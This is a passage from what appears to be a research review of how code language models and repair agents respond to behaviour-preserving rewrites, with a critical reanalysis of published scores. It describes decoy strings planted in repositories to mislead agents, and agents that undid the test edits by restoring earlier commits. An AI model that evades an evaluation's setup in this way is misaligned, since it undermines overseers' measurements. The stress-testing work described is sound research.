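| Model | LiveCodeBench, original | Loop exchange | Branch swap | CRUXEval, original | Loop exchange | Branch swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 15.8 | 20.1 |
| GraniteCode 8B | 34.9 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 32.6 | 14.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.1 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
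| Mistral 7B | 32.6 | 24.0 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 59.6 | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 23.1 | 26.2 |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 50.6 | 25.2 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 42.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 55.3 | 71.4 | 76.8 | 29.1 | 41.2 |

Unrolling had the largest effect, lowering GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench to 29.0% and Gemini 3's to 29.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even models with nearly perfect scores on the original programs are highly sensitive to such rewrites, and that their predictions depend heavily on surface syntax.

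### How many programs had a loop to rewrite

These drops are hard to interpret without knowing how many programs were eligible, because programs without a loop may count as failures. The published scores allow a rough estimate of that number. The calculations below are not by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska.

GPT-5.2 solved 72.4% of the LiveCodeBench programs after loop exchange, so at least 72.4% must have had an eligible loop. If exactly 72.4% did, GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on them, and Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved 49.1% of all programs, solved 67.8% of the eligible ones. Its original score was 62.6%, so its apparent drop of 13.6 points could be a small gain.

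The unrolling results suggest the same thing. All nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original LiveCodeBench scores, which ranged from 32.6% for Mistral to 100% for Gemini 3. If unrolling made the programs much harder to follow, strong models would probably keep more of their score than weak ones. We would expect a nearly constant fraction if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that the tool could unroll.

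The strongest evidence comes from comparing the two versions of the study. In slides from May 2025, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report much smaller drops for the same edits and models. Qwen2.5-Coder's score on CRUXEval rose from 60% to 62% after unrolling, whereas in the 2026 revision it fell from 59.6% to 16.1%. Four models have almost the same score on the unedited functions in both versions, which makes their scores on the edited ones comparable:

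| CRUXEval | Loop exchange, 2025 | Loop exchange, 2026 | Ratio | Unrolling, 2025 | Unrolling, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraniteCode | 29% | 14.2% | 0.49 | 31% | 8.1% | 0.26 |
| Mistral | 23% | 11.0% | 0.48 | 25% | 6.5% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56% | 29.0% | 0.52 | 62% | 16.1% | 0.26 |
| SemCoder | 51% | 25.2% | 0.49 | 47% | 12.8% | 0.27 |

The ratios between the 2025 and 2026 scores hardly differ between models. The simplest explanation is that the 2025 scores are shares of the variants, while the 2026 scores are shares of all 800 functions. If so, about half of the functions have a `for` loop to exchange, and about a quarter have a loop to unroll.

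On that estimate, GPT-5.2 solved about 85% of the eligible CRUXEval functions after loop exchange and about 87% after unrolling, compared with 86.0% of the originals. Its drops of 43.8 and 63.0 points would then come almost entirely from how the programs were counted.

The estimate is less precise for LiveCodeBench. The same four models have ratios between 0.80 and 0.91 for loop exchange. These are probably too high, because contest programs often have several loops and the 2026 scores seem to give credit if the model solves either of two variants. This scoring may also have inflated the 2026 renaming results. In 2025, renaming left Qwen2.5-Coder's LiveCodeBench score at 62%, but in 2026 it apparently raised the score from 62.6% to 76.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska attribute the 2026 increase to renaming, but a second chance at each program would have the same effect. It is unclear whether loop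 exchange lowered GPT-5.2's LiveCodeBench score.

The 2025 scores therefore better indicate the size of the effect. Across the six small models and both benchmarks, loop exchange changed accuracy by between −5 and +1 points, and the branch swap changed it by between −8 and +1. These figures still compare the variants with the full set of originals, and programs with loops may be harder even before rewriting.

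The slides also include a correct unrolled version of `sum_even`, so the mistake in the later listing (see the section on rewrites) is probably a misprint.

### What the counting cannot explain

After loop exchange, Gemini 3 solved 55.3% of LiveCodeBench and GPT-5.2 solved 72.4%. Both models received the same benchmark, so programs without an eligible loop can't explain the gap. Gemini 3 must have failed on some programs with an eligible loop, at least 17.1% of the benchmark or about 82 programs. It had solved all the originals, so its answers on these programs went from correct to wrong.

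But loops may not be the cause. Gemini 3 did even worse relative to GPT-5.2 after renaming, scoring 68.1% to GPT-5.2's 98.5%. After unrolling, it did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks, even though the published example of an unrolled program contains a while loop. Trouble with while loops would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Unfinished answers are one possible explanation, since the 2026 experiments limited each program to five minutes, including repeated attempts. The paper does not report how many answers were unfinished.

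SemCoder's results are clearer evidence that the form of the code matters. In the 2025 experiments, it answered each question once at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so chance should have played little part. After loop exchange, it solved some programs that it had failed in their original form, and these made up 15.0% of LiveCodeBench. Its overall score still fell from 48% to 44%, so it must also have failed many rewritten programs whose originals it had solved.

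With all five edits, the share of programs that SemCoder solved in at least one version rose from 48.0% to 84.6%. For GPT-5.2, the edits added only 2.7% of the programs in LiveCodeBench. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska are therefore right that small models often change their answers when the code changes form, but the accuracy losses in their 2026 tables are far too large.

### Whether correct answers came with correct reasoning

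Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also asked whether models that gave the right output had understood the program. They prompted each model to explain its prediction. Experts read the explanations for the LiveCodeBench programs without knowing which model had written them, and labelled each one three times. An explanation counted as sound if it correctly described how the program gets from the input to the output.

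| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

For the weakest models, about half of the correct answers came with an explanation that did not support them, which an accuracy score alone would not show. This is also a reason to expect unstable answers, since a model that reached the right output by luck may not reach it again after the program is rewritten.

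However, the labels may be too generous. One of the paper's examples of sound reasoning is about a function that counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, for which the correct output is 7. Llama 3.2 first answered 8. After being told that this was wrong, it answered 7, but its explanation listed only six numbers: "the point 1 and 2" in the first range, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the second.

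Another example asked whether "a" is an acronym of "an" and "apple". GraniteCode first answered True, then False after the feedback. Its explanation for the second answer gave the first letters of the two words as "an", when they are "aa". The feedback that True was wrong had also revealed the correct answer, since False was the only other option.

In both of these examples, and in one from GPT-5.2, the model wrote its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. In the GPT-5.2 example, the model answered 80 and then listed calculations whose largest result was 20. When told that 80 was wrong, it changed its answer to 20. Such corrections account for 8.6% of GPT-5.2's correct predictions, so its accuracy was about 89% on the first attempt and 97.5% with corrections included.

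### A second test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval without feedback or repeated attempts. Eleven were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, a small model from August 2025.

The researchers made four structural edits: exchanging loops in either direction, swapping if and else blocks, swapping the two sides of an operation, and inserting dead code. They ran each edited program on the original input to confirm that its output had not changed. In a separate test, they renamed the variables using common names from other Python projects. They also tried new inputs for the original programs, and a longer prompt that told the models to keep track of types and to consider exceptions, the errors that stop a program.

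| CRUXEval accuracy | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, input and prompt | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Four structural edits, pooled | 87.9% | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| Renamed variables | 93.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| New inputs | 96.6% | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Original program and input, longer prompt | 97.1% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

The last two rows cover the 684 programs for which the researchers found enough new inputs.

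GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points after both the structural edits and the renaming, and Spiess and colleagues conclude that it is brittle. But it lost just as much in the last row, where neither the program nor the input had changed. It scored 99.2% in the first condition and between 75% and 80% in all the others, so the high first score needs explaining. Wrongly predicted exceptions account for only about four points of the loss under the longer prompt, and the paper does not explain the rest.

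GPT-5.2 may have memorised the benchmark's answers, but that would not easily explain why its advantage on the original inputs vanished when only the instructions changed. With the longer prompt, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The model may instead have worked through the problem in the first run but answered immediately in the others. The prompt asked for only the answer, and Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings without reporting how much hidden reasoning these allowed.

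The two studies also disagree. The large loss from renaming did not recur in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's tests, where GPT-5.2 solved 86.0% of CRUXEval before renaming and 87.0% after. Gemini 3 solved only 76.8% of the unedited functions there, even with repeated attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.2% here. A difference in set-up can apparently lower this model's score on unedited code by more than 20 points, which is another reason to doubt that loop exchange caused its failures in the other study.

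The results for GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro are more useful evidence. Both models' scores barely changed with new inputs or a longer prompt, but the structural edits lowered them by a statistically significant 9.3 and 3.5 points, respectively. These drops may still have little to do with loops or branches, because Spiess and colleagues pool the results of the four edits, one of which inserts dead code. The edited programs may also be harder on average.

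Among the open models, scores fell most for two Nemotron models that NVIDIA trained to reason about code. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 47.0% to 37.2% and the 14-billion-parameter version from 68.6% to 57.9%, while renaming lowered each model's score by only about two points. Three small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were more stable, changing by between −4.5 and +0.5 points. Training for reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model's answers independent of the program's structure.

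Changing the prompt had a larger effect than any edit to the code. When the correct answer was an exception, GPT-5.2 predicted the right one in 14.8% of cases with the standard prompt, which doesn't mention exceptions. This rose to 80.6% after Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example.

They also counted the decisions each program makes as it runs, such as whether to begin another pass through a loop or whether an if condition holds. Together, the 14 models were right 58.5% of the time on programs with at most one decision and 33.7% of the time on programs with more than 27. The relationship was weak overall, and Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite trend. Still, it suggests that many models make more errors on long loops in any form, since a for loop and its equivalent while loop need the same number of passes.

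### Rewriting only the conditions

Lam and colleagues report separate results for a narrower edit, which rewrites the conditions of `if` and `while` statements into longer equivalents but keeps the loops and the order of the branches. They first gave all the programs the same formatting so that differences in layout would not affect the comparison. They then tested 17 language models, most from 2024, on both benchmarks, asking for an immediate answer.

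| Edit | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the conditions | 1.6 |
| Replacing names with placeholders | 4.6 |
| Inserting irrelevant code | 6.5 |
| All three together | 14.0 |
| Adding misleading comments | 13.5 |

Rewriting conditions lowered scores only slightly, which fits the scores Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported in 2025. Adding irrelevant code lowered scores more, which supports the suspicion that dead code, more than loop exchange, lowered the pooled scores Spiess and colleagues reported. But the studies tested different models, so this evidence is only indirect.

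Replacing names lowered scores by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where functions have descriptive names, and by 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`. The models therefore probably got some LiveCodeBench answers right by inferring a function's purpose from its name, as in the binomial example.

### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering did much better. Lam and colleagues tested o3-mini (at two levels of effort), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, all from early 2025. All scored above 93% on the original programs. The combined edits lowered their scores by at most 1.75 points, compared with 14 points for the other models.

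The three models kept their accuracy on the edited programs by writing between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much reasoning as they did on the originals. Some of this increase is expected because the irrelevant code makes the programs longer, but an invariance test that compares only the answers would not detect it.

Text could still mislead the same models. A comment with a plausible but wrong hint about the result lowered o3-mini's score on LiveCodeBench by 28.4 points at high effort, while the combined structural edits lowered it by only 0.2.

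Heavier changes to control flow reduce small models' accuracy more. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and language models on code obscured by control-flow flattening. Flattening splits a program into blocks and adds a dispatcher that uses a state variable to choose which block runs next. A reader has to track that variable as well as the program's own. All seven models tested became less accurate as the number of states in the Python programs grew. However, several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, did best on mildly obscured code, better than on the originals. The paper suggests that unfamiliar names may discourage superficial pattern matching.

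### Longer and more realistic programs

Strong models rarely fail on short functions, so a test that uses them may not detect a weakness. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) tests whether models can predict what happens in the loops and branches of more complex programs. Branches were much harder to predict when they were nested inside other branches or loops. More reasoning improved loop prediction by about 6% on average.

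In October 2026, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found that the best setting it tested predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly on shorter inputs but only 77.0% on longer ones. Accuracy was below 66% for predicting the program's state partway through a run. Output prediction is therefore not solved, but neither test used rewritten programs.

A good test of loop exchange would combine such inputs with matched programs, so that every loop has a counterpart and no program is left out of the count. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) uses matched pairs, but its programs are short and it tests a different edit. One program in each pair has a for loop, and the other has the same steps written out one after another. Names are random and every answer is a single digit, so familiar names and long outputs can't affect the comparison.

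## Tests on generating, translating and repairing code

When a model writes code, an invariance test compares verdicts on its outputs, since two correct outputs can differ in wording. Let V be a check that returns 1 if a piece of code works and 0 if it doesn't. For a program p, a rewrite T and a model M, the test asks whether

V(M(T(p))) = V(M(p)).

The check can be a set of unit tests, a comparison with the original program on random inputs, or a formal verifier, and each of these can be wrong. If both outputs fail, V is 0 both times, so a change from one wrong output to another is not counted. Most of the changes in the method-naming tests were from one wrong name to another, so change rates from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

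### Finishing half-written functions

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems. Most of its 30 or so edits change the problem description, the function's name or the layout. To test edits to the code itself, such as loop exchange, the researchers edited the first half of the lines of a correct solution, gave them to the model with the problem description, and ran unit tests on the finished function.

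They made each random edit five times with different random choices, and gave credit for a problem only if all five completions passed. This worst-case measure is strict. A model with an independent 90% chance on each variant would pass all five only 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. The relative loss is then

(pass rate on the originals − worst-case pass rate) / pass rate on the originals.

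The models always output the most likely next word, so their answers did not vary by chance. The table shows the pass rates before and after loop exchange, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B, Python | 40.2% → 38.4% (4.6%) | 45.0% → 43.2% (3.9%) |
| CodeGen 6B, Python | 51.8% → 50.0% (3.5%) | 53.5% → 49.7% (7.1%) |
| CodeGen 16B, Python | 54.9% → 53.7% (2.2%) | 57.1% → 53.2% (6.8%) |
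| CodeGen 2B, multilingual | 29.3% → 22.6% (22.9%) | 28.5% → 25.9% (9.4%) |
| CodeGen 6B, multilingual | 36.6% → 30.5% (16.7%) | 33.1% → 30.3% (8.4%) |
| CodeGen 16B, multilingual | 39.0% → 38.4% (1.6%) | 37.9% → 34.6% (8.7%) |
| InCoder 1B | 18.9% → 15.9% (16.1%) | 21.9% → 18.2% (16.9%) |
| InCoder 6B | 32.3% → 28.0% (13.2%) | 29.2% → 24.5% (15.9%) |
| GPT-J 6B | 25.0% → 21.3% (14.6%) | 17.6% → 14.9% (15.2%) |

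No model lost more than seven percentage points. The CodeGen models specialised in Python lost relatively little. Their training data may have contained more Python while loops, but they were also better at the task to begin with.

These net losses understate how many results changed. The largest Python model solved 90 HumanEval problems before the edit and 88 after it, but ten problems switched between solved and unsolved. The losses also seem to be calculated over all problems, including those whose first half contains no loop. If so, the loss on problems with a loop there was larger.

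Half-finished code brings a complication that complete programs don't have. The cut can fall inside the loop, as it would in the while version of `sum_even`:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
```

In the for version, the model only has to finish the if-else and return the total. In the while version, it must also write `i += 1`, or the loop never ends. If the rewriting tool puts that line before the cut instead, any code the model adds to the loop body runs after `i` has increased. Both placements make the completion harder, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread the loop.

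Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to edits of code syntax. With all the syntax edits combined, models lost 68% to 77% of their successes on HumanEval and 93% to 98% on MBPP. Dead code accounts for nearly all of this loss. With dead code alone, the largest Python model lost 71% of its HumanEval successes and 90% of its MBPP successes. In one failure, the tool had inserted a loop that ran zero times and contained a return statement, right where the model had to continue, and the model added only an empty line.

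### The same edit on later models

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, reused these edits with one variant per problem instead of five. Four models appear in both studies, so their HumanEval results indicate how much of each loss came from the worst-case measure:

| Relative loss on HumanEval | Loop exchange, five variants | Loop exchange, one variant | Dead code, five variants | Dead code, one variant |
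|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B, Python | 4.6% | 3.0% | 71.2% | 35.8% |
| CodeGen 2B, multilingual | 22.9% | 22.5% | 72.9% | 46.9% |
| InCoder 1B | 16.1% | 19.4% | 71.0% | 45.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 14.6% | 14.6% | 68.3% | 43.9% |

The measure hardly changes the results for loop exchange, probably because half a short function rarely has more than one loop, so the five variants are often identical. Dead code can go in many places, so the model gets five different chances to fail. Even with one variant, though, dead code lowered performance two to twelve times as much as loop exchange did.

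Liu and colleagues also tested two later models. After loop exchange, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 66.5% to 64.6% on HumanEval and from 61.2% to 61.0% on MBPP. The outcome still changed on 12.1% of the MBPP problems, or about 118. Since the total barely moved, about 60 of these went from correct to wrong and 58 from wrong to correct. The model therefore failed about a tenth of the MBPP problems it had solved before the exchange. Repeated runs of two of the models gave identical results, so these changes are probably not random.

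The other model, CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters, fell from 18.9% to 12.2% on HumanEval and from 21.2% to 9.6% on MBPP. These are the largest relative losses from loop exchange in either study. However, replacing the spaces at the start of each line with tabs raised CodeLlama's HumanEval score from 18.9% to 56.1%. The layout of the prompts apparently caused most of its failures, so its results are weak evidence about loops.

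Liu and colleagues sorted the edits by size and found that, on HumanEval, most models handled changes to whole statements better than changes to words. This is weaker evidence about loops than it seems, because the statement-level group also includes inserting blank lines and changing the grammatical form of the function's name. The prompts also differed in difficulty between the groups. Half of the word-level edits changed the function's name in prompts that contained no solution code, while five of the six statement-level edits used the easier prompts with half a solution.

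Relative losses allow for this difference. Llama 3's median loss on HumanEval was 1.8% for word edits and 0.9% for statement edits, but on MBPP it was 0.2% for word edits and 0.5% for statement edits. GPT-J and CodeLlama also lost more from statement edits than from word edits on MBPP. The study's MBPP results for CodeGen and InCoder can't be used to compare the two kinds of edit, because the figures for loop exchange and dead code are identical to those of Wang and colleagues and are probably not new measurements.

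Applying loop exchange and variable renaming to the same half-finished functions allows a more direct comparison. For Llama 3 on HumanEval, loop exchange lowered performance by 2.8%, while three kinds of renaming lowered it by between 0.9% and 3.7%.

### Translating C into Rust

Tests that use half-finished functions give the model a single attempt, but many coding tools check the model's output and let it try again. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) tested such a system in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*. The system translates C into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors.

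The model writes a translation, which a compiler and a style checker examine. If it passes, a differential fuzzer runs the C and Rust versions on many generated inputs and looks for a difference. If a check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five attempts in all. The translation succeeds if the fuzzer finds no difference within its time limit. The test set had 50 C files, 30 of them from internal car software that the models had probably not seen in training.

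Weiss and colleagues made 51 kinds of edit to the C code, including swapping `for` and `while` loops and swapping conditions. They report the results by group of edits. For GPT-4o mini, the only model in this part of the study, most edits in every group left success close to its level on the original code. The only edit they single out as harmful moves blocks of code into new functions. Swapping loops therefore seems to have had little effect, but they give no separate figure for it.

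The measure would hide a modest effect. It counts a success if any of five complete runs succeeds, the reverse of the worst-case measure in *ReCode*. If an edit lowered a model's chance of success in a single run from 60% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in five runs would fall only from 99% to 97%. An effect would also be hard to detect on many of the files, because models almost always succeeded on those of up to 500 tokens and mostly failed on those of more than 1,000.

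Feedback raised the success rate much more than the edits lowered it. On the original files, the five-run success rate was 69% when the model got one attempt per run, 78% with a second attempt and 79% with up to five. On average across random sets of 20 versions of the code, the edits lowered success by about one percentage point without feedback and by practically nothing with it. The system didn't need extra attempts to handle the edits, averaging 2.1 on both edited and original code.

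Weiss and colleagues also suggest that edits can be useful, because taking the best result from 20 versions of a file raised success by up to 9%. Part of this gain must come from the extra attempts, since 20 versions give far more chances to succeed than five runs on the original.

### Writing specifications

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* uses a stricter check, a verifier that tries to prove that a Java program satisfies the model's specification for every possible input. For a loop, the model usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. In `sum_even`, one invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the even numbers read so far.

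The flip rates of 27% to 39% reported earlier look much worse than the losses from half-finished functions. But a flip can occur only where the model succeeded on the original program, and that was rare:

| Model | Success on originals | Success on variants | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% |

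The flip rate counts only successes that became failures. Losing 29.2% of its successes would have lowered GPT-4o's score from 11.9% to about 8.4%. It scored 10.9%, so it must have gained about 2.5 points on programs it had failed before. The same calculation gives gains of about 2.2 points for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek.

Random variation would produce changes in both directions, and the models' outputs were sampled with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7. All three models scored lower on the variants, so the edits may well have hurt performance somewhat, but the flip rate overstates the effect.

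Some flips may also come from the verifier. It was inconclusive on more than a quarter of the original programs, often because the specification lacked detail. If it can prove a property of a for loop but needs an extra hint for the equivalent while loop, an equally good specification would fail on the variant. The rates also combine edits to names, expressions and statements, so they don't isolate the effect of loops or branches.

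### Agents that repair whole repositories

The largest of these studies is by Mahmud and colleagues, whose 14 validated Python rewrites supplied several examples for the section on rewrites. They tested agents that fix reported problems in real software projects. An agent receives a repository and a description of the problem, searches and edits the files, and submits a patch. The patch succeeds if it makes certain failing tests pass without breaking others. The original repository and its variants have the same tests.

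The 54 issues came from two benchmarks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers combined four models with two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results:

- The models were Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and three models from 2026: Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B.
- The scaffolds were mini-SWE agent, which gives a single agent a command line, and OpenCode, which has many specialised tools and can pass tasks to subagents.

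The study tests two scaffolds, four models and two benchmarks, which make 16 configurations. It runs each of the eight agents 40 times on each issue, for a total of 17,280 runs.

To create a variant, a program picks three of the 14 rewrites at random. For each rewrite, it selects all the files that the correct fix would change and a random share of the other source files. It then rewrites 70% of the eligible sites in each selected file. The edits targeted a median of about 7% of a repository's source lines.

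Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the fall was statistically significant in six. These are the average drops:

| Average drop, in percentage points | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, all four models | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| OpenCode, all four models | 1.65 | 3.65 |
| mini-SWE agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| mini-SWE agent with Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.2 | – |
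| OpenCode with Qwen 3.6-27B | 5.2 | – |

The 6.7-point drop was the largest in the study. Averaged over the models, mini-SWE agent solved 89% of the original Verified tasks and 76% of the Pro tasks.

The edits also made successful repairs more expensive. On Verified, the cost of a successful run rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. On Pro, costs rose with OpenCode but barely changed with mini-SWE agent. Part of the increase may come from longer files, since many of the rewrites add code that the agent has to read. Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the Verified variants, but it wrote about twice as much in each step and cost 4% more.

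### Separating the rewriting from chance

Because an agent's results vary from run to run, Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 edited variants. The difference between the two success rates estimates the effect of the edits.

One run per variant may seem too few, but it is the best use of a limited number of runs. Let σ² be the variance in difficulty between variants, measured by the agent's chance of success on each, and let ν be the average variance of a single run's result on a given variant. If the researchers make R runs in total, with K runs on each variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is

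(Kσ² + ν) / R.

This is smallest when K is 1. Five runs on each of four variants would also total 20, but an unusually hard variant would then affect a quarter of the results instead of a twentieth. The drawback is that one run per variant can't show which variants were hard.

Twenty runs of each kind are still too few to judge a single issue. At a success rate of 80%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only a difference of at least roughly 25 points can be distinguished from chance. Of the 432 combinations of issue and agent, 14 had a difference that large. At least two of the 14 were improvements, including a rise of 55 points on an issue in the plotting library seaborn.

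The averages are more informative because random swings partly cancel out. Success fell in 142 of the 432 combinations and rose in 80. Chance alone should produce about as many rises as falls, so this suggests that the edits did some harm.

The six significant results need more caution. If the edits had no effect, we would expect about one of the 16 configurations to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, so six is more than chance would normally produce. But Mahmud and colleagues calculated significance with an approximate method that may understate the uncertainty with so few runs. Under a stricter bound, which holds for any number of runs, the margin is 7 to 8 points, more than the largest drop. The calculations also treat the 54 issues as fixed, so they don't show that other issues would give similar results.

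The comparisons between models are even less reliable. Mahmud and colleagues describe a "jagged robustness frontier" because Qwen was the most stable model with mini-SWE agent on Verified and the least stable with OpenCode. Qwen's drops with the two agents differ by 5 points. If every issue had a success rate of 80%, a difference of up to 6.6 points between two configurations could arise by chance. The true margin is smaller, because agents solve some issues every time and others never, but testing whether each drop differs from zero doesn't show that the drops differ from each other.

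### Where the largest drop came from

Three issues account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. The average drop for the other 23 is about 2.5 points. One of the three comes from Element Web, a chat program written mostly in TypeScript. The rewrites change only Python files, so they probably didn't touch the code that needed fixing and are unlikely to have caused a large loss there. The other two come from Open Library, which is written largely in Python.

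Even where the edits did cause the loss, the design can't attribute it to loops or branches. Four of the 14 rewrites change their structure: the branch swap, for-loop rewriting, while-loop unrolling and splitting a compound condition. Most of the others rename variables, rearrange expressions, split text strings or add code that does nothing. Two plant decoys, which are unused strings or methods containing words from the issue description. With three rewrites drawn at random:

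| Content of a variant | Share of variants |
|---|---|
| At least one of the four loop and branch rewrites | 67% |
| For-loop rewriting | 21% |
| At least one kind of decoy | 40% |
| Nothing but loop and branch rewrites | 1% |

These are shares of the random draws, and a rewrite that is drawn may still find few eligible sites.

Mahmud and colleagues read the records of 20 runs to see how the edits affected the agents. The problems they identify come mostly from edits to things other than loops or branches. In one Open Library run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by several unused strings that contained it. In a run on the testing tool pytest, Kimi K2.5 attributed a failed test to a string that the edits had split in two, and submitted an incorrect patch. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 spent time working out complicated conditions that were always true, then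 tried to fix them in its patch.

Mahmud and colleagues also define two tests that would separate these causes, but they have not run either. One applies a single rewrite at a time, and the other uses only edits that resemble ordinary refactoring.

### Why the drops are smaller than in output prediction

The agents' results are not very different from those in the more reliable comparisons of output prediction, where losses were mostly below ten points. The agents look much more stable next to the large drops that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported, but most of those drops probably came from the way programs were counted.

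There is still good reason to expect smaller effects in repair. An agent can run the code, detect a mistake and reread the file, whereas a model predicting an output usually gets one attempt and can't run anything. The results of Weiss and colleagues support this explanation, since the small average loss from their edits disappeared when the model received feedback.

The edits also reached only part of each repository, and an agent may need to understand only a few functions to fix an issue. To predict an output, a model must follow every step that affects the result, so a mistake in one rewritten loop can make the answer wrong. Some agents removed the edits. MiniMax M2.5 found them in the latest commit of the browser project qutebrowser and restored the earlier code. Agents had done this so often before the main experiment that the researchers limited the number of files that could contain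 decoys.

The choice of issues may also matter. Mahmud and colleagues kept issues that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, so that they could see whether the edits turned successes into failures. If these issues were easier than average, the agents may have been able to solve them even if the edits made them harder. The original repositories are also public, so an agent that knows them from training could have an advantage on the unedited code, as discussed in the next section.

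The nearest comparison with newer models, such as GPT-6 Sol, is the vulnerability study by Zhu and colleagues. Its agents were told not to run the code, and they lost about a third of their successes after edits to branches. This fits the idea that running code protects agents from the effects of rewriting. But those edits were far larger and the task was different, so a fair test would give the same agents the same rewritten repositories with and without permission to run the code.

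## Why answers change: unfamiliar syntax, memorised benchmarks or harder code

Researchers often treat a changed answer as proof that a model follows the surface syntax of a program and not its behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. The original and the variant do the same thing.
2. The model answered correctly on the original and incorrectly on the variant.
3. A model that works out what a program does would give the same answer to both.
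4. So the model did not work out what the program does, but relied on how it was written.

A faulty rewrite makes step 1 false, and random variation alone can produce the result in step 2. Even if steps 1 and 2 both hold, step 3 is true only of a model that never makes mistakes. Most people who can add 148 and 77 would make more mistakes adding the same numbers written as CXLVIII and LXXVII, but that doesn't mean they can't add.

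A changed answer has at least three possible explanations besides reliance on surface syntax. The variant may be code that people rarely write, the model may have memorised the original, or the variant may be harder to follow. All three can apply to the same result, and the first two overlap with reliance on syntax. Distinguishing them still matters because each leads to a different conclusion about how the model would do on other code.

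### Code that people rarely write

Models learn from code written by people, so they may do worse on forms people rarely write, such as `for (; P; )`. A programmer who never writes such loops has little reason to worry about these failures, but someone trying to hide a security hole from a detector could choose unusual forms deliberately.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong and colleagues asked developers how natural such rewrites are. Based on interviews with four senior developers, they defined a rewrite as unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks its coding conventions. Ten other developers then judged 1,098 rewrites of buggy Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. Five developers judged each rewrite, and the table counts a verdict only if at least four agreed.

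| What the rewrite changes | Rewrites | Natural | Unnatural | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 854 | 61% | 16% | 23% |
| Expressions | 140 | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Statements | 104 | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Elsewhere the paper reports that 62.4% of statement rewrites are unnatural, apparently from a different count. Eight of the nine statement rewrites change loops or branches, including loop exchange, the branch swap and both ternary edits. The paper's example of an unnatural rewrite is a branch swap that moves an else-if chain inside the first block.

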